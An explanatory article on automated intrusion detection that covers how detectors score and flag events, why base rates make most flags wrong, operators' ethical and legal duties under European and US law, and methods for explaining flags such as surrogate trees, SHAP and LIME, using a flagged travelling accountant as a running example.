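# Automated Intrusion Detection: Duties of Transparency, Fairness and Accountability

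## How an automated detector produces a flag and a response

Intrusion detection is the practice of watching networks, devices and user accounts for signs that someone is using them without permission. The intruder may be an outsider running ready-made attack software, a thief with a stolen password or an employee abusing legitimate access. Research on automating this work began in about 1980 because computers recorded far more activity than people could read, and they still do. A detector is software that examines those records and produces flags. A flag marks an event, device, address or account as suspicious, and security workers mostly call it an "alert" or "alarm". A flag can lead to a response, most often containment, which means cutting off the suspected device, account or address.

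For example, an accountant travelling for work logs in to her firm's network at 3 a.m. over a mobile connection to finish a client's filing. Her mobile carrier gives many customers the same public internet address. A detector flags the login, and security software isolates her laptop from the network. Nobody restores the connection until morning, and by then the filing deadline has passed.

Five parties have a stake in what happens that night. The accountant's firm is the operator, the organisation that runs the detector on its systems. The vendor supplies the detector. The analyst is the security worker who reviews flags. At 3 a.m. the analyst may well work for another company, since organisations often outsource off-hours monitoring, according to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 security staff. The accountant is the flagged person. Bystanders did nothing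 to attract a flag but are still harmed, including the client whose filing is late and, if the firm also blocks the mobile address, every other customer who shares it.

### From raw records to a flag

A detector starts from raw records, such as packets (the small units in which data travels over a network), server logs of who connected and what they did, and laptop records of events such as a program starting or a file changing. Software turns these records into features, which are measured properties that help indicate whether an event is suspicious. For a login, the features might include the hour, the country, the distance from the previous login, whether the account has used this device before, and how many other people use the same address.

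The detector then combines the features into a score and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the accountant's login scores 84 out of 100, mostly because of the hour and the unfamiliar address. Her firm has set the threshold at 80, so the detector flags the login. A threshold of 90 would have let her through, but also a thief who used her password at the same hour from the same sort of address. Whoever sets the threshold, usually long before anyone logs in, is choosing whether to risk more false alarms or more missed intrusions.

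*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes these steps in a working product. The system takes flags from individual detectors and groups related ones into an "incident". It describes each flag by 67 numerical features and five categorical ones, such as severity and the detector that raised it, then condenses these to about 40 numbers. The numbers go to a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, which Microsoft trained on the grades that customers' analysts had given to past incidents. Another random forest recommends a response, which may be to contain the user, isolate the machine or stop a virtual machine. Customers see a recommendation only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set for 90% precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

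### Kinds of detector

Detectors differ in how they determine what is suspicious. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described two basic strategies that remain in use. One is to use signature rules, in which people specify patterns of bad behaviour in advance and software searches for them. These rules catch known attacks with little effort but miss new ones. They also match text regardless of its meaning. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners at seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' systems. In one case, a customer sold a folding table, and every sale triggered a rule against database attacks, apparently because the product's name resembled the command "drop table". The team could not safely switch the rule off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study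 of detection rules at a working centre, found that rules matching a general characteristic, which practitioners believe improves coverage, significantly increase analysts' workload.

An anomaly detector learns what is usual and flags departures from it. It can therefore catch attacks that nobody has described before, as well as insiders who misuse their legitimate access. Axelsson noted that a patient attacker can gradually train the software to treat the attack as normal. Behaviour analytics applies the same idea to individual users or devices, often as a running risk score. It is the most likely source of the accountant's flag, since she departed from her own habits but did nothing that matches a known attack.

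Supervised classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled malicious or harmless. Their results can be no better than those labels, and labels in this field are inconsistent, as the disputes below over the word "false" show.

Most organisations run several of these at once. In the SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey (Lemon, 2025), 53% of respondents reported using machine learning to detect threats. Respondents trusted tools that monitor individual devices most, with 89% calling them effective or extremely effective, compared with 67% for behaviour-based analysis and 52% for tools based on AI or machine learning. These ratings are respondents' opinions rather than measured error rates. By mid-2026, 79% of Crowley's respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

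### Review and response

Flags from many detectors usually go to one system, which combines them with logs and background information for an analyst. The analyst asks whether the activity is still going on, what programs were running and whether anyone has recently changed the network. Local knowledge matters a great deal. At one centre that Alahmadi and colleagues visited, a burst of strange traffic turned out to come from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned to the analysts. Someone who knew that the accountant was travelling could clear her flag in a minute, but an outside provider may have no way of knowing. Interviewees also said that analysts who serve outside customers tend to pass on too many flags for fear of missing something.

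Analysts also have too little time to investigate every flag. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) reports that nearly half go uninvestigated. A vendor sponsored the paper, but readers can check its arithmetic: 4,500 flags a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy about 94 analysts full time.

Software increasingly determines which incidents analysts look at first. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the ranking method that Microsoft has deployed to tens of thousands of customers. The software breaks each incident into components, such as its severity, the attack technique and whether an important machine is involved. A component's basic weight depends on its rarity and is log((N + 1)/(n + 1)), where N is the number of past incidents and n is the number that contained the component. A component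 present in one incident in a thousand therefore weighs about ten times as much as one present in half of them. Security researchers can adjust the weights, mostly downwards, and each repetition of a component adds less than the last. The incident's score is the sum over its components. A high score means that an analyst should look at the incident soon, not that it is an attack, though the two are easy to confuse. The ranking still matters to the accountant because, once her laptop is isolated, her place in the queue may determine how long it stays isolated.

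Language-model agents take over part of the analyst's job. An agent reads a flag, searches the logs for evidence, and either closes the flag or passes it to a person. Microsoft offers one that began with phishing emails and now also handles some flags about user accounts and cloud services, a feature still in preview.

An agent's design greatly affects how many attack flags it misses. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity that included an attack and gave agents 1,247 flags to sort, 225 of which belonged to the attack. Five common designs wrongly closed between 40% and 70% of the attack flags. Agents often searched for related activity, found nothing and treated the empty result as evidence that the flag was harmless. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict,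 another challenges it and a third judges between them. This system requires stronger evidence to close a flag than to pass it on, and it missed 3.1% of the attack flags.

The last step is the response, which an analyst may order or software may start without a person's prior approval (autonomous response). In Lemon's survey, 66% of organisations had partly automated their responses and 13% had fully automated them. Some of this automation is very simple. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where since 2020 a router has blocked addresses linked to certain flags in real time, with no human involved. This works well against a machine scanning for weaknesses, but less well for a mobile address shared by hundreds of people, because the block affects all of them.

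### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Suppose an operator's systems handle 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. The base rate, the share of all sessions that are malicious, is 0.01%. The detector catches 99% of malicious sessions. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless sessions it flags, is 0.1%. In most respects, this is an excellent detector.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
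|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Yet only 99 of its roughly 1,099 daily flags are correct, a precision of about 9%. Ten flags in every eleven fall on harmless sessions. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f,

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

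When b is tiny, the term for harmless events makes up most of the denominator. In the example, catching every attack would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 50%.

Axelsson made this argument with the example of a small site that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be, because people stop believing a device that is usually wrong. The evidence for this loss of trust came from studies of power stations and paper mills, since nobody had yet run the experiment in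 computer security.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, a 2022 review, found that researchers were still unclear about how low a false positive rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, from the same year, describes a classifier for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than expected, and attributes the excess to the base rate. The researchers still preferred extra false positives, which analysts could sift, to missed attacks. That preference is sensible as long as a false flag takes up only an analyst's time, but it looks much harder to justify when the flag automatically isolates someone's laptop.

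Headline figures can hide all of this. The detector in the example classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, but software that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. The vendor Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its AI, which doesn't show how many flags for real attacks the AI also closed. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on security work. GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 flags correctly, including all 50 harmless ones, but a model that mistook 1% of harmless flags for attacks would also, more often than not, sort all 50 correctly.

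A second check can help a great deal. The results that Tsegai and colleagues report for their best system imply that it wrongly passed on about 12 of 1,022 harmless flags. If it made errors at the same rates on the 1,099 flags in the example, it would pass on about 96 real attacks and 12 harmless sessions, raising precision from 9% to almost 90%. Error rates in a workplace seldom match those in a test so closely, but the calculation suggests that when the operator responds matters as much as the quality of the detector. Most of the laptops an operator isolates after the second check will be the right ones, whereas isolating them on the first flag will be wrong ten times out of eleven.

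### What surveys count as false

In Lemon's survey of security teams, 73% named false positives as a main challenge in detection, up from 64% a year earlier, and 62% said they encountered them frequently or very frequently. The survey did not define the term, and practitioners use it for quite different things.

The best-known number in the field comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of the alarms at that centre were false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues took the title of their interview study from this estimate. It refers to the share of flags that are wrong, which can be much higher than the false positive rate. The detector in the example above has a false positive rate of 0.1%, but 91% of its flags are wrong. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents for sorting flags, nevertheless cites the interview study for "false-positive rates approaching 99%".

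The interviews showed that most of these flags were what practitioners call benign triggers, in which the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For instance, a rule may correctly flag an outdated, vulnerable version of Java that a company knowingly keeps because an old system depends on it. Alahmadi and colleagues therefore warned against reading the 99% as a measure of how badly the technology performs.

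Larger datasets support the distinction, although the proportions vary. Customers' analysts graded the incidents that Freitas and Gharib studied as 19% true, 35% false and 46% "benign positive". The last category has no standard definition, and most of the model's mistakes involved it. Yang and colleagues examined 115 million network flags raised between 2018 and 2022 and found that only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. They also sorted the flags from the final two years by cause, and found that 49% were benign triggers, 27% were failed attacks and 24% remained unexplained. Whether a failed attack counts as a false alarm depends on the definition, because an analyst may ignore the flag even though nobody has been wrongly accused.

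The accountant's login is a benign trigger. The detector correctly calculated that the hour was unusual and the address unfamiliar. A vendor could record the flag as a correct detection and her firm could record it as noise, but she lost a night's work either way. Anyone given an error rate by a vendor or operator needs to ask whether it counts cases like hers.

Her firm still had reason to worry about a login like hers. Of the 11 successful attacks in the period that Yang and colleagues studied, seven began with the takeover of an existing user's account. Four of the 11 set off no relevant network flag and were discovered through the account's owner or some other source. The researchers explain that detection is difficult partly because legitimate users also log in from abroad.

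## What those who run a detector owe, and to whom

When a detector flags an accountant's login, her firm can wrong its clients by ignoring the alert, since a thief with her password could reach their tax records. It can also wrong the accountant by cutting her connection when she is only working late in a hotel. Writers on cybersecurity ethics have tried to work out what an operator owes to each party, and legislators have turned parts of both duties into law.

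### The duty to detect

Clients give an accounting firm their bank details, payrolls and tax histories, but only the firm can see who logs in to the servers that hold them. When an intruder copies the files, much of the harm falls on the clients, so a firm that considered only its own losses would spend too little on monitoring. Failing to monitor therefore wrongs the clients, besides being bad business. In their analysis of the literature on value conflicts in cybersecurity, Christen, Gordijn and colleagues identify preventing harm as the field's main ethical motivation. Neglecting security can violate values such as trust and the expectation of safety, according to CORDIS's *European experts resolve cybersecurity's social issues*, a summary of the EU-funded research project CANVAS.

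The firm also owes this duty to its employees and to strangers. It holds its employees' records, and if a thief uses the accountant's account, she may have to explain things she never did. Formosa, Wilson and Richards (2021), in *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics*, describe how attackers hijack innocent people's devices and use them to flood websites with requests, so an intrusion the firm overlooks may lead to an attack on someone else.

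Regulators have punished operators for poor monitoring. In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator fined the hotel company Marriott £18.4 million over an intrusion that had gone unnoticed for about four years. The intrusion began in 2014 at Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought two years later. Among other things, the regulator criticised poor monitoring of databases and of accounts with special privileges.

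The duty requires only reasonable effort, since no operator can catch every intruder. It also does not determine what an operator may do after the detector flags something. The firm's duty to its clients is a good reason to examine logins made at 3 a.m., but isolating a laptop needs further justification.

### What limits the monitoring

Monitoring creates risks of its own. A few months of login records can reveal when an accountant works, where she sleeps and perhaps that she spent a week in hospital. Security staff can see all this, and so can an intruder who gains access to the logs.

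Necessity requires an operator to consider whether less information would do. To spot a stolen password, it helps to know the time, device and rough location of a login, but the text of the user's messages adds little. Proportionality requires that the benefit justify the intrusion on privacy, even when no milder method works as well. Recording every keystroke might catch a few more intruders, but it would give the firm a transcript of everything its employees type, which is hard to defend in an ordinary office.

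Incident responders, who deal with suspected intrusions, have written similar limits into a professional code. EthicsfIRST, from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2019), sets out 12 duties. The forum had teams from 539 organisations when it launched the code in October 2020, according to Dark Reading's *FIRST Announces Cyber-Response Ethical Guidelines* (2020). Under the code, responders should adjust what they collect as an investigation changes, leave irrelevant data out of their reports and destroy collected data in line with retention policies. They should also do their utmost to remove bias from their decisions, including bias built into algorithms. All these duties are recommendations, which a team may set aside for valid reasons after weighing the consequences.

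Employees need to know that their employer examines their logins, but a full description of the detector would also help an intruder avoid it. The conflict is limited because employees and intruders want different details. Employees need to know which records the employer keeps, why, who sees them and what may happen after the detector flags a login. They don't need to know the threshold for a flag, which the employer can show to an auditor or a staff representative who agrees to keep it confidential.

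Bystanders have usually not agreed to anything the operator does. Formosa and colleagues discuss "blackhole filtering", in which an operator facing a flood of malicious traffic discards all or a large share of the requests to the targeted site. This can keep other services running, but it also shuts out legitimate users, often with no explanation, which could be serious for someone who urgently needs a medical record. The operator can reduce this harm by buying more bandwidth, though a large enough attack will overwhelm that too. Buying it shifts some of the burden from bystanders to the operator, which seems fair when the operator is protecting its own service.

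### Where the frameworks disagree

Ethicists haven't agreed on a single list of principles. Formosa and colleagues compared five earlier frameworks, whose lists ranged from three principles to 15, with accountability appearing twice in the longest. They propose five principles of their own, borrowed from medical ethics and AI ethics:

- Beneficence: security technology should benefit people.
- Non-maleficence: nobody should use it to harm people intentionally or to make life worse overall.
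- Autonomy: people should be able to make informed decisions about how others use it in their lives.
- Justice: it should promote fairness and equality.
- Explicability: people should be able to understand it and know who answers for it.

In the accountant's case, the list mostly shows what is at stake. Isolating her laptop may protect clients, but it harms her, overrides her choice and leaves her without an explanation. The researchers say that principles can carry different weights in different situations, and that they aim to help professionals recognise conflicts rather than resolve them. The firm therefore can't use the list to decide whether to isolate the laptop.

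One way to decide is to add up the expected harms. The detector in the earlier example flags about ten harmless sessions for every attack it flags. If isolation reliably stops an attack, it is worthwhile on this view when it prevents more than about ten times the harm a mistaken isolation causes. A firm with thousands of clients could easily conclude that it does. Someone who gives priority to the person facing the worst outcome would isolate even more readily, because a client whose identity is stolen may suffer for years, while the accountant has lost one night.

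Under a rights-based approach, which has strongly influenced European law, many small benefits can't outweigh a serious wrong to one person. The test is whether the firm could have protected its clients while interfering less with the accountant. FIRST similarly advises responders to avoid causing additional harm and, where possible, to consult their "constituents" before changing their systems. The accountant was awake and online, so the firm could have sent a prompt to her phone.

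All these approaches would favour the prompt if it works, since it protects the clients with little burden on her. If she doesn't answer, adding up harms supports isolating the laptop, and so does concern for the worst-off client. A rights-based approach may accept isolation too, but as a temporary measure that obliges the firm to reach her and reconnect her quickly. Waiting until morning is hard to reconcile with that obligation.

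The responders' code also leaves open who should be consulted. A team's constituents are the people or organisations it serves. If an outside company monitors the firm's network at night, that company's constituent is arguably the firm, and calling the firm's duty manager might be enough. The principle of autonomy, however, concerns the accountant herself.

When responders face a dilemma, FIRST advises them to consider, preferably with a colleague, who may be affected, and to choose the option that infringes their duties least. If outside pressure makes this impossible, it advises them to record the dilemma and proceed, possibly under protest. Because software can isolate a laptop within seconds, people need to have this conversation earlier, when they decide what the software may do.

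### European law on both sides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) pushes operators to detect intrusions, though it does not explicitly require a detector. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. An organisation must also normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Recital 87, regulators should consider whether the organisation had measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach had occurred, so an operator can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to look for breaches.

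The NIS2 Directive of 2022 is more explicit. It covers "essential" and "important" organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and health, and requires them to have procedures for handling incidents, including detecting them. It also makes their managers answerable for security. Accounting isn't one of the listed sectors, so the accountant's firm probably falls outside the directive. A company that monitors other organisations' networks may well be covered, although its duties concern the systems it uses to provide its service rather than every customer's laptop.

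For such companies and several other kinds of digital provider, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets detailed monitoring requirements. Providers must automate monitoring as far as feasible and carry it out "in a way which minimises false positives and false negatives". Whoever sets the threshold must still trade one kind of error against the other, and the regulation doesn't specify how to weigh a missed intruder against a wrongly flagged employee. One recital suggests a milder response to a login like the accountant's. When someone connects from an unusual place, on an unusual device or at an unusual time, the provider can ask for additional proof of identity.

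NIS2 also encourages the use of AI. Recital 51 of the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, calls on member states to encourage AI and other technology that could improve the detection of attacks. Its use should comply with data protection law, including the principles of accuracy, data minimisation, fairness and transparency. The GDPR already imposes these conditions on anyone who processes personal data, and the recital's encouragement of AI can't be read as an exemption from them. *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, a guide to the directive by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that under recital 89 organisations should adopt AI or machine-learning tools "where appropriate". Neither recital obliges anyone to buy an AI detector.

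Monitoring also needs a legal ground under the GDPR. Recital 49 recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate". ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* explains that recitals aren't binding by themselves but guide the interpretation of the articles. The relevant article, 6(1)(f), also requires that the organisation's interest not be outweighed by the interests or rights of the people whose data it uses, so the accountant's firm can't justify every kind of monitoring on security grounds.

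Organisations under NIS2 may have a second ground for their security processing, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2026) notes may count as fulfilling a legal obligation. If an employer relies on legitimate interests, a flagged person may object for reasons relating to her own situation, and the employer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. She doesn't have this right when the employer relies on a legal obligation, so a stronger duty to detect can leave her with fewer ways to challenge the processing.

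### Monitoring employees in Europe

Employees depend on the organisation that monitors them, which weakens any claim that they agreed to be monitored. The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer recorded his messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for personal use of the internet.

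By 11 votes to six, the judges found that Romania had failed to protect his right to respect for private life and correspondence. Company rules banned personal use of its computers, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him in advance that it might read his messages. The judges listed what national courts should examine:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began
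- how far the monitoring went, and whether it covered only the flow of messages or also their content
- what reasons the employer had, with weightier ones needed for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method was available
- what consequences followed for the employee
- what safeguards the employee had.

The Romanian courts had mentioned the need to protect the company's computer systems from damage, but the Grand Chamber considered this theoretical, since nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had put them at risk. The accountant's firm is in a stronger position because it had an actual unusual login to examine and could do so without reading anything she wrote. Its position would weaken if it had never told her about the monitoring, or if her manager later used the same records to question her working hours.

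The EU's data protection authorities issued Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work. They regard employees' consent as an unsuitable legal ground for processing their data in most cases, because employees can seldom freely refuse their employer. They also advise employers to put much more weight on preventing misuse than on detecting it. For instance, an employer who doesn't want staff to visit certain websites should block those sites rather than record everyone's browsing.

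The opinion applies this to a device that decrypts employees' internet traffic and inspects it for malicious content. Such a device could record everything they do online. The authorities suggest setting it to block suspicious traffic without keeping permanent logs, and to send the employee to a page where she can ask for a review. If the employer needs logs, it can set the device to store them only after signs of an incident. Blocking protects privacy because the employer doesn't have to read or keep as much. But a block is what harmed the accountant, so the value of preferring prevention depends on the quality of the review and on having someone available to carry it out, even at 3 a.m.

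### Monitoring in the United States

US law also requires some firms to look for intrusions. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule counts businesses that prepare income tax returns as financial institutions. They must monitor and log what authorised users do and have controls designed to detect unauthorised access to customer information. If the accountant's firm prepares tax returns for American consumers, it has a legal duty to monitor her account.

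The main federal limit on reading communications is the Wiretap Act, which generally prohibits intercepting their content in transit. It makes an exception for providers of a communication service, whose staff may intercept messages in the normal course of their work when this is "a necessary incident" to providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. In *United States v. Mullins* (1993), a federal appeals court applied this exception to American Airlines, which had monitored its reservation system while investigating misuse by a travel agent. Because the interception must be "necessary", a provider needs a real connection between what it intercepts and the threat it faces, and can't rely on the exception to read employees' messages out of curiosity.

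Much of the accountant's case falls outside this prohibition, because the hour and internet address of a login aren't the content of a message. A separate statute on recording such data has its own exception for providers protecting their property or users. Many employers also rely on consent, obtained through a policy or a notice on the login screen. US law accepts such consent far more readily than the European authorities do.

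Neither provider exception requires the firm to tell the accountant anything, but some state laws do. Since 2022, New York has required private employers who monitor employees' email, phone or internet use to notify them in writing when they are hired. The law exempts processes that manage the type or volume of email or internet use, provided they don't target a particular individual and are used only to maintain or protect the computer system. An ordinary spam filter fits this description well, but behaviour analytics is a less clear fit because it profiles each user.

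## Explaining why a detector flagged something

People use "transparency" for at least four kinds of information, and an operator can provide any one of them without the others. For example, an employer that gives the written notice New York requires tells the accountant that it monitors her logins. She still doesn't know why her laptop lost its connection at 3 a.m., and the analyst who finds her flag in the queue may not know either.

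### Four kinds of transparency

| Kind | What people learn | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | That a detector exists, which records it examines and what may follow a flag | Employees, before a flag; bystanders whom a block may affect |
| Insight into the model | Which patterns the detector relies on in general | The vendor and the operator |
| Reasons for one flag | Why the detector flagged this login | The analyst, within minutes; the flagged person, soon afterwards |
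| Error rates | How often the detector flags harmless events and misses attacks | The operator, before buying; anyone disputing a flag |

Publishing the detector's entire code would help outsiders understand the model, but an accountant whose login was flagged still wouldn't know what the software had recorded about that login. The operator can give her a true reason for the flag without revealing the whole model, which matters if the operator fears that intruders will study it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tests ways of doing this for credit decisions.

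Error rates can't explain why she was flagged, but they affect how much weight the flag deserves. If only 9% of a detector's flags are correct, as in the earlier example, even a flag with a clear and accurate explanation is probably wrong. The vendor that built the detector may need insight into the model as much as anyone, because developers often don't know what their software has learned.

### Detectors that people can read

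Some detectors need no separate explanation. If a signature rule flags ten failed passwords in a minute, the rule is the reason for the flag. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the user has logged in from this country before and whether the device is new. The path through the tree is both the calculation that produced the flag and the reason for it.

Such a path may still mean little to an accountant. *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite the path for people who know nothing about machine learning. The researchers quizzed readers on what the tree would have decided if the facts had been different. This is a better test than asking them whether the text was clear, because people can think they understand something when they don't.

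A decision tree is readable only if it is small. Nobody can follow a random forest of several hundred trees, or a neural network that takes in raw packets. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) argues that replacing such models with readable ones is generally impractical, because the useful patterns in network data are too complex for people to specify. Critics cited in the paper reply that explanations added afterwards are often misleading, and they doubt that complex models are more accurate. The case for a readable model looks strongest for logins like the accountant's, which have perhaps a dozen features that anyone could name.

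### Surrogate trees

When a detector is unreadable, an expert can train a decision tree to imitate it and read the tree instead. Jacobs and colleagues built Trustee to do this. Trustee first collects the detector's classifications of the data used to train it. It draws a random sample, usually about 30%, and trains a tree to predict those classifications. Wherever the tree and the detector differ, Trustee adds the detector's classification to the data. It repeats this, typically 50 times, then keeps the tree that matches the detector most closely and prunes it to the few branches that cover the most cases.

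A different sample might produce a different tree, so Trustee runs the whole procedure about ten times and chooses the tree that agrees most with the others. The aim is to learn what the detector does, and a tree that caught more attacks than the detector would be no use for that.

The researchers applied Trustee to published models that had reported excellent results. One was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic with at least 99.9% precision. It read 784 bytes of each session, but the surrogate tree reproduced all its test verdicts using three bytes that had nothing to do with VPNs. The network had learned to recognise a difference in how the traffic was recorded. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, so the same position in the file held different information in the two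 groups.

Another model detected Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate in a number from 0 to 1, was a perfect 1. But the test data contained as few as three Heartbleed samples, and the attacker had left the connection open in every recorded attack. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks in which they closed the connection, and the model missed all of them.

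A third model used 4,480 features and scored 0.999. Its surrogate tree relied heavily on "time to live", a counter in each packet. The counter's starting value depends on the sender's operating system, and it falls as the packet passes through routers. In this dataset, all the attacks came from outside the network and all the harmless traffic came from inside. A detector that had learned this pattern could flag a travelling employee mainly for connecting from outside with the wrong operating system.

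A surrogate tree can match every decision a detector makes and still give an incomplete account of how the detector reaches those decisions. According to the tree for the VPN model, changing the three bytes should have made the network misclassify every VPN session. When the researchers changed them, its accuracy stayed exactly the same because the network could use other shortcuts. Its F1 score dropped only when they altered the first 128 bytes, falling from 0.955 to 0.398, roughly what a coin toss would achieve.

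Jacobs and colleagues found or suspected similar faults in all seven models they examined. They point out that a shortcut shows a model is untrustworthy, but failing to find one doesn't prove the model sound. The models were research prototypes and are now several years old, but researchers still train and test detectors on similar data. A later thesis by Ludovico used explanation methods to examine newer datasets, including HIKARI-2021, and found persistent problems in them too.

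### Shapley values and the accountant's login

A surrogate tree describes a detector's general behaviour. To explain a single flag, researchers often use SHAP, which Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, call a leading method for intrusion detection. SHAP divides a score among the features that produced it. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a way of sharing a group's earnings fairly among its members. For feature i out of a set N of n features, the contribution is

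φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the detector's score when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the score when it joins the others. The first bracket is a weight. The result is what i adds on average over every order in which the features could arrive.

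Suppose a simplified version of the accountant's detector considers only the hour and the location, and flags any login that scores above 0.80. It gives 0.05 to a login with neither signal, 0.25 to one with an odd hour alone, 0.35 to one with an odd location alone, and 0.85 to one with both. There are only two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

Hour: ½ × (0.25 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.85 − 0.35) = 0.35

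Location: ½ × (0.35 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.45

The contributions add up to 0.80, the difference between her score of 0.85 and the 0.05 that an ordinary login would get. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

These figures obscure the effect of the odd hour and the odd location occurring together, which she would probably want to know about. On their own, the hour adds 0.20 and the location 0.30. Together they add another 0.30, which the formula splits equally between them. A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the outcome, would be plainer: if she had logged in from the same hotel in the afternoon, her score would have been 0.35 and the detector wouldn't have flagged her.

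None of this shows that the accountant is an intruder. A thief who used her password at the same hour and from the same place would get the same score and contributions. The 0.45 is also not a probability. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends including SHAP values in forensic reports, but cautions that they describe statistical relationships between features and predictions. They don't identify causes and can't by themselves prove malicious intent. A manager who found "location: 0.45" in a disciplinary file could easily mistake it for evidence against her.

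The calculation is harder for real detectors. The dataset with the Heartbleed attacks has 78 features, which can combine in about 3 × 10²³ ways, so software has to estimate the contributions from a sample of combinations or use the model's structure to calculate them. It also needs a way to represent an absent feature, since a detector can't score a login that has no location. Software commonly fills the gap with values from a set of other events, and a different set can produce different contributions for the same login.

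Other methods involve similar choices. LIME creates many altered copies of an event, records the detector's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the scores of those closest to the original. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), an overview of the field, warns that the explanation describes this formula, which may not match the detector. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, two methods for neural networks, compare the event with a reference input, such as one with every feature set to zero.

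### Whether the explanation matches the detector

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the detector actually relied on. In the credit experiment above, the researchers treated each explanation as a rule and checked it against the model's other decisions. LIME's rules gave the wrong answer for 3% to 20% of the applicants about whom the model had made the opposite decision. Reasons taken from the model's own rules were never wrong.

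A common way to test an explanation of an opaque detector is to remove or replace the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the detector's score changes. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compared four methods on 2,000 data points and found DeepLIFT more faithful than SHAP. *Extending XReason* (2025) used a stricter standard, a formal method that identifies a minimal set of features responsible for a prediction and guarantees that the answer is correct. The paper compared this answer with the rankings from the usual methods, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. SHAP averaged only 0.14 and LIME 0.18. The comparison is a little harsh because the formal method ranks all the features in its set equally, so even a good ranking would usually score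 below 1.

Which explanation method performs best also depends on the choice of test. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that explanation methods often have a detector score traffic that couldn't exist, such as a session whose smallest packet is larger than its largest. These scores have no bearing on real events, but they still influence the explanation. The paper proves that if a method uses only valid traffic, two detectors that respond identically to such traffic will receive the same explanation, whereas they may receive different ones without that restriction.

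They then compared standard methods with versions designed to respect the rules of network traffic, using four datasets and three types of model. LIME's faithfulness score changed sign in five of 12 comparisons. For neural networks, SHAP came first under both approaches, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT swapped places behind it. Standard LIME seemed perfectly repeatable in six settings, giving the same top features on every run, but in the modified version the average overlap between runs was only 0.575, where 1 is perfect.

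Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same detector. On one dataset, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation of −0.137 between the feature rankings that LIME and SHAP gave for a single type of neural network. If the accountant's firm used such a detector, the firm could tell her that the hour mattered most or that the location did, depending on which method it used. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) reports that a small change to an event can alter its explanation even when the prediction stays almost the same. The researchers conclude that having an explanation is no evidence that it is reliable.

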